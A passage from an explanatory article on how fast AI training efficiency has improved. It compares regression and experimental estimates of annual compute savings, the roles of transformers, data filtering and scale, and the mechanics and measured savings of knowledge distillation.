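The estimates remain uncertain when more models are included. When the team estimated k from all models with known training compute, they got 0.22 and a saving of 2.7× a year, with an interval from 1.1× to 6.5×. This slope is probably too high, because models with more compute also tended to have better methods, and a slope that is too high makes the saving too low. When they added release date to the regression, the saving rose to 20× a year, with an interval from 7× to 40×. But that regression has to separate the effects of compute and release date, which rose together, a problem the Llama families were meant to avoid.

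The central estimate also rises from 6× to 9× a year if the trend in b follows the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. All these estimates assume that k stays the same over time, which would be wrong if better methods help more at larger scales.

### A regression on 809 models

Both of the language-model equations so far treat differences between developers as noise. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson measured those differences directly. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, scored on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. If p is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, their equation is

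ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which, unlike a percentage, has no upper limit. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to lift a model from 50% to 69%. The period effect is the improvement that all developers shared. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, and the remainder is specific to each model.

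The compute saving equivalent to a period effect is the factor by which compute would have had to grow to raise the score by the same amount. After allowing for compute and developer, models in the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) have log-odds 0.692 higher than models in the first (October 2022 to September 2023). A tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a rise of 0.789 in log-odds, so the period effect equals 0.692/0.789 = 0.877 tenfold increases, a saving of 10^0.877, or 7.5×. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the saving is roughly 3.5× a year.

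The middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, has an effect of 0.702, slightly larger than that of the last period. The point estimates therefore place all the shared progress between the first two periods and none after that, rather than showing a steady 3.5×. The standard errors are large enough to allow for some later progress, but the regression gives no evidence of it.

The 7.5× also depends heavily on which models are in the regression. For the 122 models from major developers, the published coefficients imply a shared saving of 2.2× over the whole sample, and the underlying period effect isn't statistically significant. Splitting those models at the median training compute, with 61 in each half, gives 1.7× for the smaller models and about 50× for the larger ones. This is partly because the slope on compute is less than half as steep among the larger models. The same sensitivity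 affects the Llama estimate.

Even the full sample contains less independent information than its size suggests, because many of the 809 models are modified copies of the same originals. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers found training-data sizes for 211 base models, which underlie 770 of the leaderboard's entries.

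Differences between developers are much larger than the shared gain. Microsoft gets about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models as a possible part of the "secret sauce", so some of Microsoft's advantage may come from the teacher models' compute, which the equation doesn't include.

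They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole increase. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which subtracted 1.3.

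This comparison relies on a guess about GPT-4.5, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size or training data. For 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, the researchers used outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When they repeated the analysis without those models, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, and compute growth at the frontier fell from nearly 5,000-fold to about 80-fold. Compute still contributed the most, at 1.5 in log-odds against 0.7 for shared progress, but the ratio was two to one instead of four to one, so the 80–90% figure should carry less weight than the finding that compute contributed the most.

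Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use when answering. Including them makes frontier progress appear less dependent on scale. The paper therefore describes the frontier up to early 2025, before reasoning models led it, and its figure for compute's share may not hold for later models.

### Whitfill's objection

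If developers differ this much, the 2024 equation wrongly treats any two developers who release a model on the same day as having equally good methods, because its effective N and D grow only with time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can badly bias the estimated rate of progress, because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

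Suppose the developers with the best methods also use the most data. Their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the equation includes only the amount of data, so it overstates the effect of data and β is too large. The estimated rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement divided by β, so it is too low.

The bias can also go the other way. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has much better methods than xAI. Anthropic could then release the leading model with a modest dataset and would have little reason to use a bigger one, while xAI would use a huge dataset to make up for its weaker methods. Across the two companies, more data would seem to help very little, so the estimate of β would be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

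There is some evidence for the second case. Experiments that varied the amount of data while holding the method fixed found a β of around 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper's estimate is around 0.04. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the paper overstates the growth rate about ninefold. Correcting the whole 8.4-month halving time by that factor would lengthen it to more than six years, which is equivalent to progress of about 1.1× a year.

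Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, because the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho's team had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the scale of the models in their data. Ho still accepts the general point, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his Epoch AI essay.

Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the bias might be, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The standard analysis gave a rate of 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume, but they show that even the direction of the error depends on the correlation, which nobody has measured well.

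In the regression on 809 models, developers that build larger models appear to tend to get less out of each unit of compute. This correlation would make the usual estimates too high, but it isn't statistically significant, and the regression covers a later period than the 2024 paper.

The objection applies less to the later studies. Estimating k within a family of Llama models holds the method fixed, much as an experiment would, but applying the result to other developers requires assuming that they have the same slope as Meta. Developer effects control for lasting differences between companies, but not for the 41-fold spread among models from the same company. The result would still be biased if a developer used the most compute on its most promising method. Whitfill would prefer experiments in which the researcher, not the developer, decides how much compute each method gets.

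### Comparing the estimates

The table converts each estimate into an annual compute saving. Three of the estimates come from the Rosetta Stone paper and use essentially the same data, yet they range from 2.7× to 20×, so how a study separates the effect of compute from that of time can affect its estimate more than which models it includes.

Epoch AI also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×. For the 2024 paper, it uses updated data and gives an interval of 1.5× to 64×, which is wider than the original. Ho's own best guess for all software progress, including post-training, is around 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. This range is a judgement rather than the output of a model, and it includes Scher's estimate of 20×.

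Most of this evidence is consistent with a rate of several times a year, but it only weakly supports any particular number. The intervals understate the uncertainty because each is calculated as if its model's equation were correct, and none accounts for the bias Whitfill describes.

| Estimate | Models released | What it measures | Annual compute saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012 to about 2022 | Accuracy at recognising images | 2.5× | 1.4×–10× |
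| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Prediction loss, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, slope from Llama families | Up to 2025 | Combined benchmark capability at the frontier, without distilled models | 6× | 1×–50× across families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, slope from all models | Up to 2025 | The same | 2.7× | 1.1×–6.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, regression on compute and date | Up to 2025 | Combined benchmark capability | 20× | 7×–40× |
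| Mertens and colleagues | Oct 2022 – Mar 2025 | MMLU-Pro score, progress shared by all developers, without reasoning models | About 3.5× (7.5× in total) | Roughly 2×–5×, counting only the error in the period effect |

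## How much progress do experiments find without a teacher model?

Controlled experiments avoid the bias that Whitfill describes, and they can also exclude teacher models. If every model starts from random weights and trains on the same ordinary text, none of its efficiency can come from a larger model's outputs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments of this kind to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for the years up to 2023. They trained every model on C4, a collection of web pages from 2019 filtered with simple rules, such as dropping lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, and measured performance by prediction loss. The models had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the final runs took three days on eight chips.

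### Putting the old parts back

The team began with ablations, in which they removed one part of a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters or swapped it for an older one. To measure how much worse each change made the model, they compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's main operation | Normalisation after it | 1.87× |
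| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | Less than 1.05× |

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. The optimiser determines how each training step changes the weights, and the learning-rate schedule sets the size of those steps. Position encoding marks where each token is in the passage, and the activation function transforms values between one set of weights and the next.

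The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Excluding the optimiser, that product is 3.55×. But when Gundlach and colleagues reversed the other four changes at once, the resulting "Retro Transformer" needed only 1.33× as much compute as the modern one, based on curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7×, which is still below 3.55×. The researchers' explanation is that older components work poorly in a modern model, so swapping them in one at a time exaggerates what each change contributes.

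Some improvements are hard to test on a tiny model, so the team took estimates from earlier research: up to 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 1.68× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to 3× for better data. Their total includes only the mixture-of-experts estimate because the other two are so uncertain. Everything they tested or looked up came to less than 100× at small scale, far below 22,000×.

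### The transformer's growing advantage

The missing factor seems to come from scale. Before the transformer, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a passage one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, tuned the learning rate for each design, and fitted a curve to the best results:

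loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

C is training compute, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes 19% of the transformer's loss above 1.9, but 14% of the LSTM's.

The effect of that difference grows with compute. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gap of about 77-fold. The 29-fold figure also appears to involve some extrapolation, because on the published curve an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach 4.4, while the largest LSTM in the experiment used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, as estimated by the 6ND rule.

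The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, but the benefit of the smaller changes since 2017 doesn't seem to depend on scale. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and switching the optimiser hardly changed the exponent.

A second scale-dependent innovation was Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 correction by Hoffmann's group to how developers should split compute between parameters and training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect algebraically instead of training models. Under the earlier formula from Kaplan's group, the best use of 10²² FLOP is a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. Under the corrected formula, it is a model with about 5 billion parameters trained on 320 billion tokens. By their equation, the correction saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 3× at 10²² and about 7× at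 10²³. These savings assume that developers followed the old formula before 2022, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

Together, these changes give a gain of 3,360× over the LSTM at the compute of a typical notable 2023 model, or about 2.1× a year since 2012. Switching from LSTMs to transformers with the old split contributes 352×, and correcting the split contributes 3.7×. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts, contributes only about 2.6×. Because the gains multiply, the team compares them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total.

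The full 3,360× is less than a sixth of the 22,000× gain to be explained. It accounts for most of that gain only on a logarithmic scale, where it covers about four-fifths.

### How scaling can look like invention

Suppose that AI researchers adopt the transformer in 2017 and from then on only train bigger models. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the advantage would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Anyone who measured progress against the LSTM would see efficiency rise steadily and might wrongly credit many inventions instead of one.

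The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with an LSTM, these models' efficiency grows exponentially, by about 63% a year in the paper's first version. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models' advantage stays at 2× every year if mixture-of-experts gives a constant gain, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

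A developer who couldn't increase compute would miss most of this growth. Using the first version's figures, Forethought compares a 21,400× gain by 2025 along the historical path of rising compute with a 155× gain for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the gain comes from the switch to the transformer.

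It's less clear how far this explains the estimate by Ho and colleagues. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats their eight-month halving time as mostly an artefact of this kind. One commenter on the essay objects that their data include many models of different sizes from after 2018, so the regression shouldn't show progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. That is right in principle, but an equation with a single exponent for LSTMs and transformers would understate how much transformers benefit from compute, and so could overstate progress over time.

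### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

The largest transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule. In the team's equation, the Chinchilla correction gives a 3.7× saving at about 10²² FLOP, so the total depends on extrapolating the curves to about 50,000 times as much compute.

The curves fit the measured points closely, and the formal error in each exponent is at most 0.001. To see what a larger error would do, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or from 1.8× to 2.6× a year. With A held fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. This second test is harsher than necessary because it also changes the losses predicted for models they had trained.

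A 25% error is plausible if the team didn't find the best settings for the LSTM. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was part of the standard LSTM recipe, but turning it off lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. That drop is equivalent to using roughly eight times the compute on the LSTM's fitted curve, which is about the whole gap between the LSTM and the transformer at the smallest scale. The team found this improvement but may have missed others, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs.

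The paper's revision is another sign of how sensitive the total is. The first version estimated a gain of 6,930× from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23× a year, which is about twice the current total. The share of the gain that depends on scale barely changed, from 89% to 88%.

Accounting for other omissions would raise the total. The models read passages of only 128 tokens, so the experiments don't measure the benefit of techniques for handling long documents. The 2× for mixture-of-experts may also be too low at large scale. Forethought cites two studies that put it at 7× with 10²² FLOP and 20× with 10²⁰. In both studies the gain grows with compute, which suggests that mixture-of-experts, the largest gain that Gundlach's team counted as scale-independent, may depend on scale. Their estimates differ too much to settle on a number, but replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total to nearly 12,000×.

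### Ten times since 2018?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* extends the accounting to early 2026. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better architectures, optimisers and similar changes have made training less than 10× more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. It attributes 2× to 3× to mixture-of-experts and less than 1.5× in total to the other changes that Gundlach's team examined, and it allows another 2× for everything the team left out.

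These are guesses, and the essay's author admits to having no experience training language models. An earlier version estimated 3× to 5×, but commenters persuaded the author to raise it, partly by pointing out missing techniques. One commenter lists techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's experiments didn't cover, including new ways of sharing work between experts, training models to predict several tokens at once, and the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credits with about 2× on its own. A member of Gundlach's team replied that most of these came after mid-2023, when their study ends. That is a fair defence, but it means the experiments offer little evidence about the most recent years.

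In the same commenter's comparison of Gopher, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, Gopher needed about a tenth of the compute to reach the same HellaSwag score. Gopher is the oldest of the three, so this is weak evidence that algorithms improved over time. The essay's author suggests that the training data made the difference, since Gopher's dataset held 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the dataset used for the other two. Better tuning at DeepMind, which developed Gopher, could also explain the gap.

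Another dispute concerns engineering that makes chips run closer to their top speed. The commenter collected figures for the share of peak speed that large training runs achieve. It was 30% for one system in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025, and the highest figure on the list was 55%. Engineers did a great deal of work over those years, but much of it went into offsetting the delays from connecting more chips. None of this work reduces the number of operations, so it doesn't count as a compute efficiency gain in the sense used here.

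Programming work that makes chips run closer to their peak speed is easy to count twice. In the essay's hypothetical example, a company buys more chips, sees its share of peak speed fall from 60% to 40%, and restores it to 60% through better programming. The company might record a 1.5× software gain, but the growth in its compute already includes that gain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improvements were worth about 4× a year. The essay suggests that some of this figure may come from such double counting, though it could not verify this.

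### Where a 600-fold saving came from

As a test of these estimates, the essay takes nanochat, a small training project by Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By Karpathy's account, nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight newer chips, for $73. The essay suggests this breakdown of the 600-fold fall in cost:

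| Source | Factor | Reduces training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Yes |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | No |
| Better data | 8× | Yes |

Only learning algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Together they account for 40×, or about 1.7× a year over seven years. But the essay's author chose the four factors to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so the breakdown shows only that the account is possible. One commenter doubted an earlier, larger figure for hardware use, because GPT-2 ran on chips that already worked close to their peak. If that factor is lowered, another must be raised to keep the product at 600.

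Nobody has tested the 8× for data by training nanochat on GPT-2's text, but there are reasons to expect a large effect. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu, a much more carefully selected set of educational pages. The tests also reward educational knowledge.

### Data against design

A broader argument for the importance of data is that models have improved a lot while their designs have changed little. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, but it performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training text contains a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks test. On this view, most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and much of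 the improvement is in the skills that developers measure. Llama 2 may well know more about subjects that benchmarks don't cover, such as the contents of old web forums.

The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3 and Llama 2 were also trained on different amounts of text, and any synthetic text from a stronger model would mean the comparison doesn't exclude a teacher. A better test would be to train both old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

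In 2026, researchers did this on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, to Ultra-FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. They trained the combinations from scratch with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, used the same tokeniser for all of them, and looked for the best split between model size and data. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset resembled it.

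Matching the old dataset's result at 10¹⁹ FLOP took 12.0× less compute with newer data, and matching the old recipe's result took 3.7× less with newer recipes. The researchers also measured the joint gain, which was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. That is about a third of the 44× expected if the two gains were independent.

Noise alone doesn't easily explain the gap. Subtracting one standard error from each separate gain still leaves a product of about 26×, while adding one to the joint gain raises it only to about 20×. The researchers nevertheless describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because an additive model with a fixed effect for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The fit uses a single compute budget, with one training run per combination. If newer data raises the score under nearly every recipe, the additive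 model will explain most of the variation even if the newest recipe and newest dataset together add less than the sum of their separate gains.

Part of the shortfall may also come from scale. The newest combination needs only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the 2019 combination's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If recipe improvements help more at larger scale, they will look weaker at the smaller compute level. Gundlach's team found a similar shortfall when comparing the LSTM with the modern transformer. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. In both experiments, multiplying the separate gains overstated the total by about a factor of three.

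Because the gains from data and recipes overlap, the contribution of each depends on which changes first. Changing the data first gives a 12× gain, and the recipes then give another 1.25×. Changing the recipes first gives 3.7×, and the data then gives about 4×. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image recognition, gives about 7× for data and 2× for recipes. Data contributes more in either order, but its lead is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

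This result may not hold for frontier models. The researchers think many recipe improvements were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs stable, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to show that benefit. They tuned the recipes only lightly, and the estimates depend on which recipe and dataset represent each year. Oddly, the Pile, a large and varied collection that includes legal opinions and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks reward ordinary English prose.

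Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering, because they can store less of their training data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until no filtering was best. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal. Models trained on 8 billion tokens scored higher on HellaSwag with FineWeb-Edu, a filtered subset of FineWeb, than with FineWeb itself. At 380 billion tokens, those trained on FineWeb scored higher on HellaSwag and two other tests of everyday reasoning.

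### A large model in the filter

None of these small models was trained to imitate a larger model's answers, but a larger model helped select the training data for some of them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the FineWeb team built one such dataset, FineWeb-Edu. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team then trained a small classifier to predict those scores, ran it over the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

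Ultra-FineWeb, the 2025 dataset in the grid experiment, was also filtered by a classifier trained partly on data from large models. Wang and colleagues trained it on 300,000 examples of good text and 300,000 of ordinary text. The good examples included pages that a language model had rated above 4, educational text written by language models, real textbooks, and popular explanations from Reddit. The classifier then selected existing web pages, so the dataset didn't contain the synthetic examples unless they were already on the web.

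The large model only helped to select the text that the small model learns from, so this isn't distillation in the usual sense. But its scores still affect what the small model learns, and the usual count of training compute leaves out the large model's compute. If the pages that Llama scored averaged 1,000 tokens, scoring them took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, six times as much as the largest training run in the grid. That figure excludes training Llama, which took far more compute.

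The effect can be large. In the FineWeb team's test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 33% on MMLU after training on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb. A model of the same size reached 33.6% after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, so the filter alone reduced training compute by about 9× on that measure, compared with 12× from six years of better data in the grid.

However, MMLU is the benchmark most favourable to filtering. Guessing scores 25% on it, and this close to that level, a small rise in score can match the gain from a lot of extra compute. The filter also selects for the kind of knowledge MMLU tests. Averaged over the FineWeb team's benchmarks, filtering raised the score by only about two points, and in Wang's comparison it lowered some scores in longer training. The teacher's indirect contribution could therefore account for anywhere from a little to most of the 12× gain.

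Some models that researchers might treat as free of teachers were also trained on data filtered this way. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, Meta used the same technique on the training data for Llama 3. Ho and colleagues' slope relies partly on Llama 3.1, and removing distilled models from a dataset wouldn't remove the help a teacher gives through filtering. One way to measure that help would be to repeat the grid's 2025 column with the version of FineWeb from before the classifier was applied, which was filtered with hand-written rules. Any drop in the 12× would be a first estimate of how much the filter's teacher contributed.

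## How does distillation work, and how much compute does it save?

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate predictions or text supplied by a large model (the teacher). A large model that only filters web pages helps select the small model's training data but doesn't supply it. Developers mostly want small models because they cost less to run, but a teacher can also reduce the compute needed to train the student. In direct comparisons, the saving ranges from nothing to about tenfold, depending on the stage of training, how long the student trains, and whether the test resembles what the teacher supplied.

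### Learning from probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a version with an adjustable temperature:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

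*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes how BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, completes the sentence "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful". BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and low ones to many other words. In a simplified example, a teacher with a three-word vocabulary might produce logits of 5 for "day", 4 for "life" and −1 for "spoon". Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 would change their probabilities from 73%, 27% and 0.2% to 50%, 39% and 11%.

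In ordinary training, the target is the token that actually came next. In distillation, the target is the teacher's whole distribution. Hinton and colleagues recommended a weighted average of the two losses, which in symbols is

loss = (1 − λ) × L_text + λ × T² × L_teacher

L_text = −ln q(actual next token), at a temperature of 1

L_teacher = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ, with both models at temperature T

The pᵢ are the teacher's probabilities and the qᵢ are the student's. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Hinton's team generally got the best results with most of the weight on the teacher's term. Raising the temperature to T weakens the teacher's influence on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so multiplying the teacher's term by T² compensates.

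The three-word example shows why a distribution is worth more than a single correct token. Suppose the student currently gives "day" 50% and the other two words 25% each. At a temperature of 1, the push that training gives each of the student's logits is proportional to the target probability minus the student's own:

| Target | "day" | "life" | "spoon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text continues with "day" | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
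| The text continues with "life" | −0.50 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| The teacher's distribution | +0.23 | +0.02 | −0.25 |

If the text continues with "day", ordinary training counts "life" and "spoon" as equally wrong, although "life" would also have been a good ending. In Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, Vinyals described the same problem in image recognition, where a network got the same penalty for mistaking a dog for a fox as for mistaking it for a pizza. Hinton called the information in the teacher's wrong answers "dark knowledge".

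Ordinary training eventually teaches the student the same probabilities. If "day" follows 73% of the time and "life" 27%, the average of the first two rows, weighted by those frequencies, is exactly the third. But estimating a 27% probability to within about three percentage points takes roughly 220 occurrences of the same context, while the teacher provides the number at once. The teacher therefore mainly removes noise, and this helps less as the student trains on more text.

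In an early test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. This probably overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors had no protection against overfitting (memorising its training examples), and the large network's probabilities provide some.

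Language model developers often use a simpler loss. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that a temperature of 1 gave the best students, and that ignoring the actual next token (λ = 1) worked about as well as the best mixture. Softening probably matters less for text because the next word is often uncertain, whereas a digit usually has one obvious label.

### Other ways to use a teacher

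The teacher's full probability distributions take a lot of storage. Google's Gemma 2 models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, each token of training text requires about half a megabyte. Developers can instead store probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or run the teacher alongside the student.

Developers can also have the teacher write text and train the student on it with the ordinary loss. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works even with a commercial model that returns only text. The student learns from one token at each position instead of the teacher's full distribution, but developers can choose what the teacher writes about and generate as much text as they need.

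Some distillation uses reasoning traces, which include the teacher's intermediate steps as well as its answer. The student learns from these steps how to work through a problem. According to Quanta Magazine, the NovaSky lab at Berkeley trained a reasoning model called Sky-T1 this way for less than $450. That sum covered further training of an existing model, but not the cost of making that model or its teacher.

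Synthetic data, such as textbook passages and exercises written by a model, extends the idea to pre-training. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi series as an example of how much this can improve efficiency. The teacher's contribution is harder to isolate here because synthetic data also changes the topics in the student's training data. A gain could come from the teacher's knowledge or from a better choice of topics.

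A student trained on a teacher's text is trained only on contexts that the teacher produced, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on responses it generates itself. The teacher computes its next-token probabilities at every position in each response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

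Alibaba combines both methods for its smaller image-and-text models. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), each student first trains on responses from teacher models, which is called off-policy distillation. The student then generates its own responses, and training reduces the difference between its probability distributions and the teacher's, as measured by KL divergence.

The student can also start from the teacher's weights. In pruning, a developer removes the less useful parts of a trained model, such as whole layers, and then trains what remains with the original model as the teacher. Nvidia made its Minitron models this way. Pruning makes the model much worse, and the later training has to recover the lost performance. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), a model that had lost half its parameters scored 40% on MMLU before distillation, compared with 25%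 for random guessing.

### The DistilBERT figure

DistilBERT, the best-known early example, combines pruning and distillation. Sanh and colleagues kept every second layer of BERT and trained the smaller model to imitate the original. It has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, it scored 77.0, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5.

DistilBERT's developers report training it for about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, or 720 chip-hours. They compare this with RoBERTa, a later and much more heavily trained version of BERT, which took a day on 1,024 of the same chips, or 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT's training therefore used about 2.9% as many chip-hours as RoBERTa's. Epoch AI quotes an earlier article of its own that gives 3% as the ratio to BERT's training compute, or 30 to 40 times less, but this is probably a mistake, since DistilBERT's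 developers don't compare its training compute with BERT's.

If that is the source of the 3%, the figure combines BERT's score with RoBERTa's compute, so it doesn't measure the compute saved at fixed capability. The saving relative to BERT is unclear, partly because Google trained BERT on a different kind of chip.

The saving also comes partly from starting the student with BERT's weights. When Sanh and colleagues started the student from random weights instead, its GLUE score fell by 3.7 points. When they kept BERT's layers but removed the loss on the teacher's probabilities, it fell by 3.0. Inheriting weights therefore mattered at least as much as distillation in the usual sense. The 720 chip-hours don't include the compute that produced those weights.

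### Same student, with and without a teacher

A better test is to train the same student twice, once with a teacher and once without. Google did this for *Gemma 2* (2024). A model with 2 billion parameters trained without a teacher on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks. The same model averaged 67.7 when trained with a 7-billion-parameter teacher on the same number of tokens.

Google also compared smaller students by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the prediction loss, so lower is better:

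| Student's parameters | From scratch | With a 7-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

The distilled model with 400 million parameters matches the perplexity of the ordinary one with a billion. If both trained on the same number of tokens, which Google doesn't state, distillation reduced the student's training compute by 2.5×. Kaplan found that ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. By that rule, the three perplexity gaps correspond to compute savings of between 1.8× and 2.5×, which is similar to the first estimate. Both estimates are rough because Google rounded the perplexities to whole numbers.

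This evidence isolates the effect of distillation better than a comparison of released models does. For example, Google credits distillation with the improvement from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 at 2 billion parameters, but the architecture also changed.

The saving can disappear if running the teacher counts towards the budget. *Knowledge Distillation vs. Pretraining from Scratch* (2024) compared the two methods for small models like BERT, using the same total compute for each. Ordinary distillation did no better on GLUE than training from scratch. TinyBERT and MiniLM, two distillation methods that train the student to match some of the teacher's internal calculations, did notably better.

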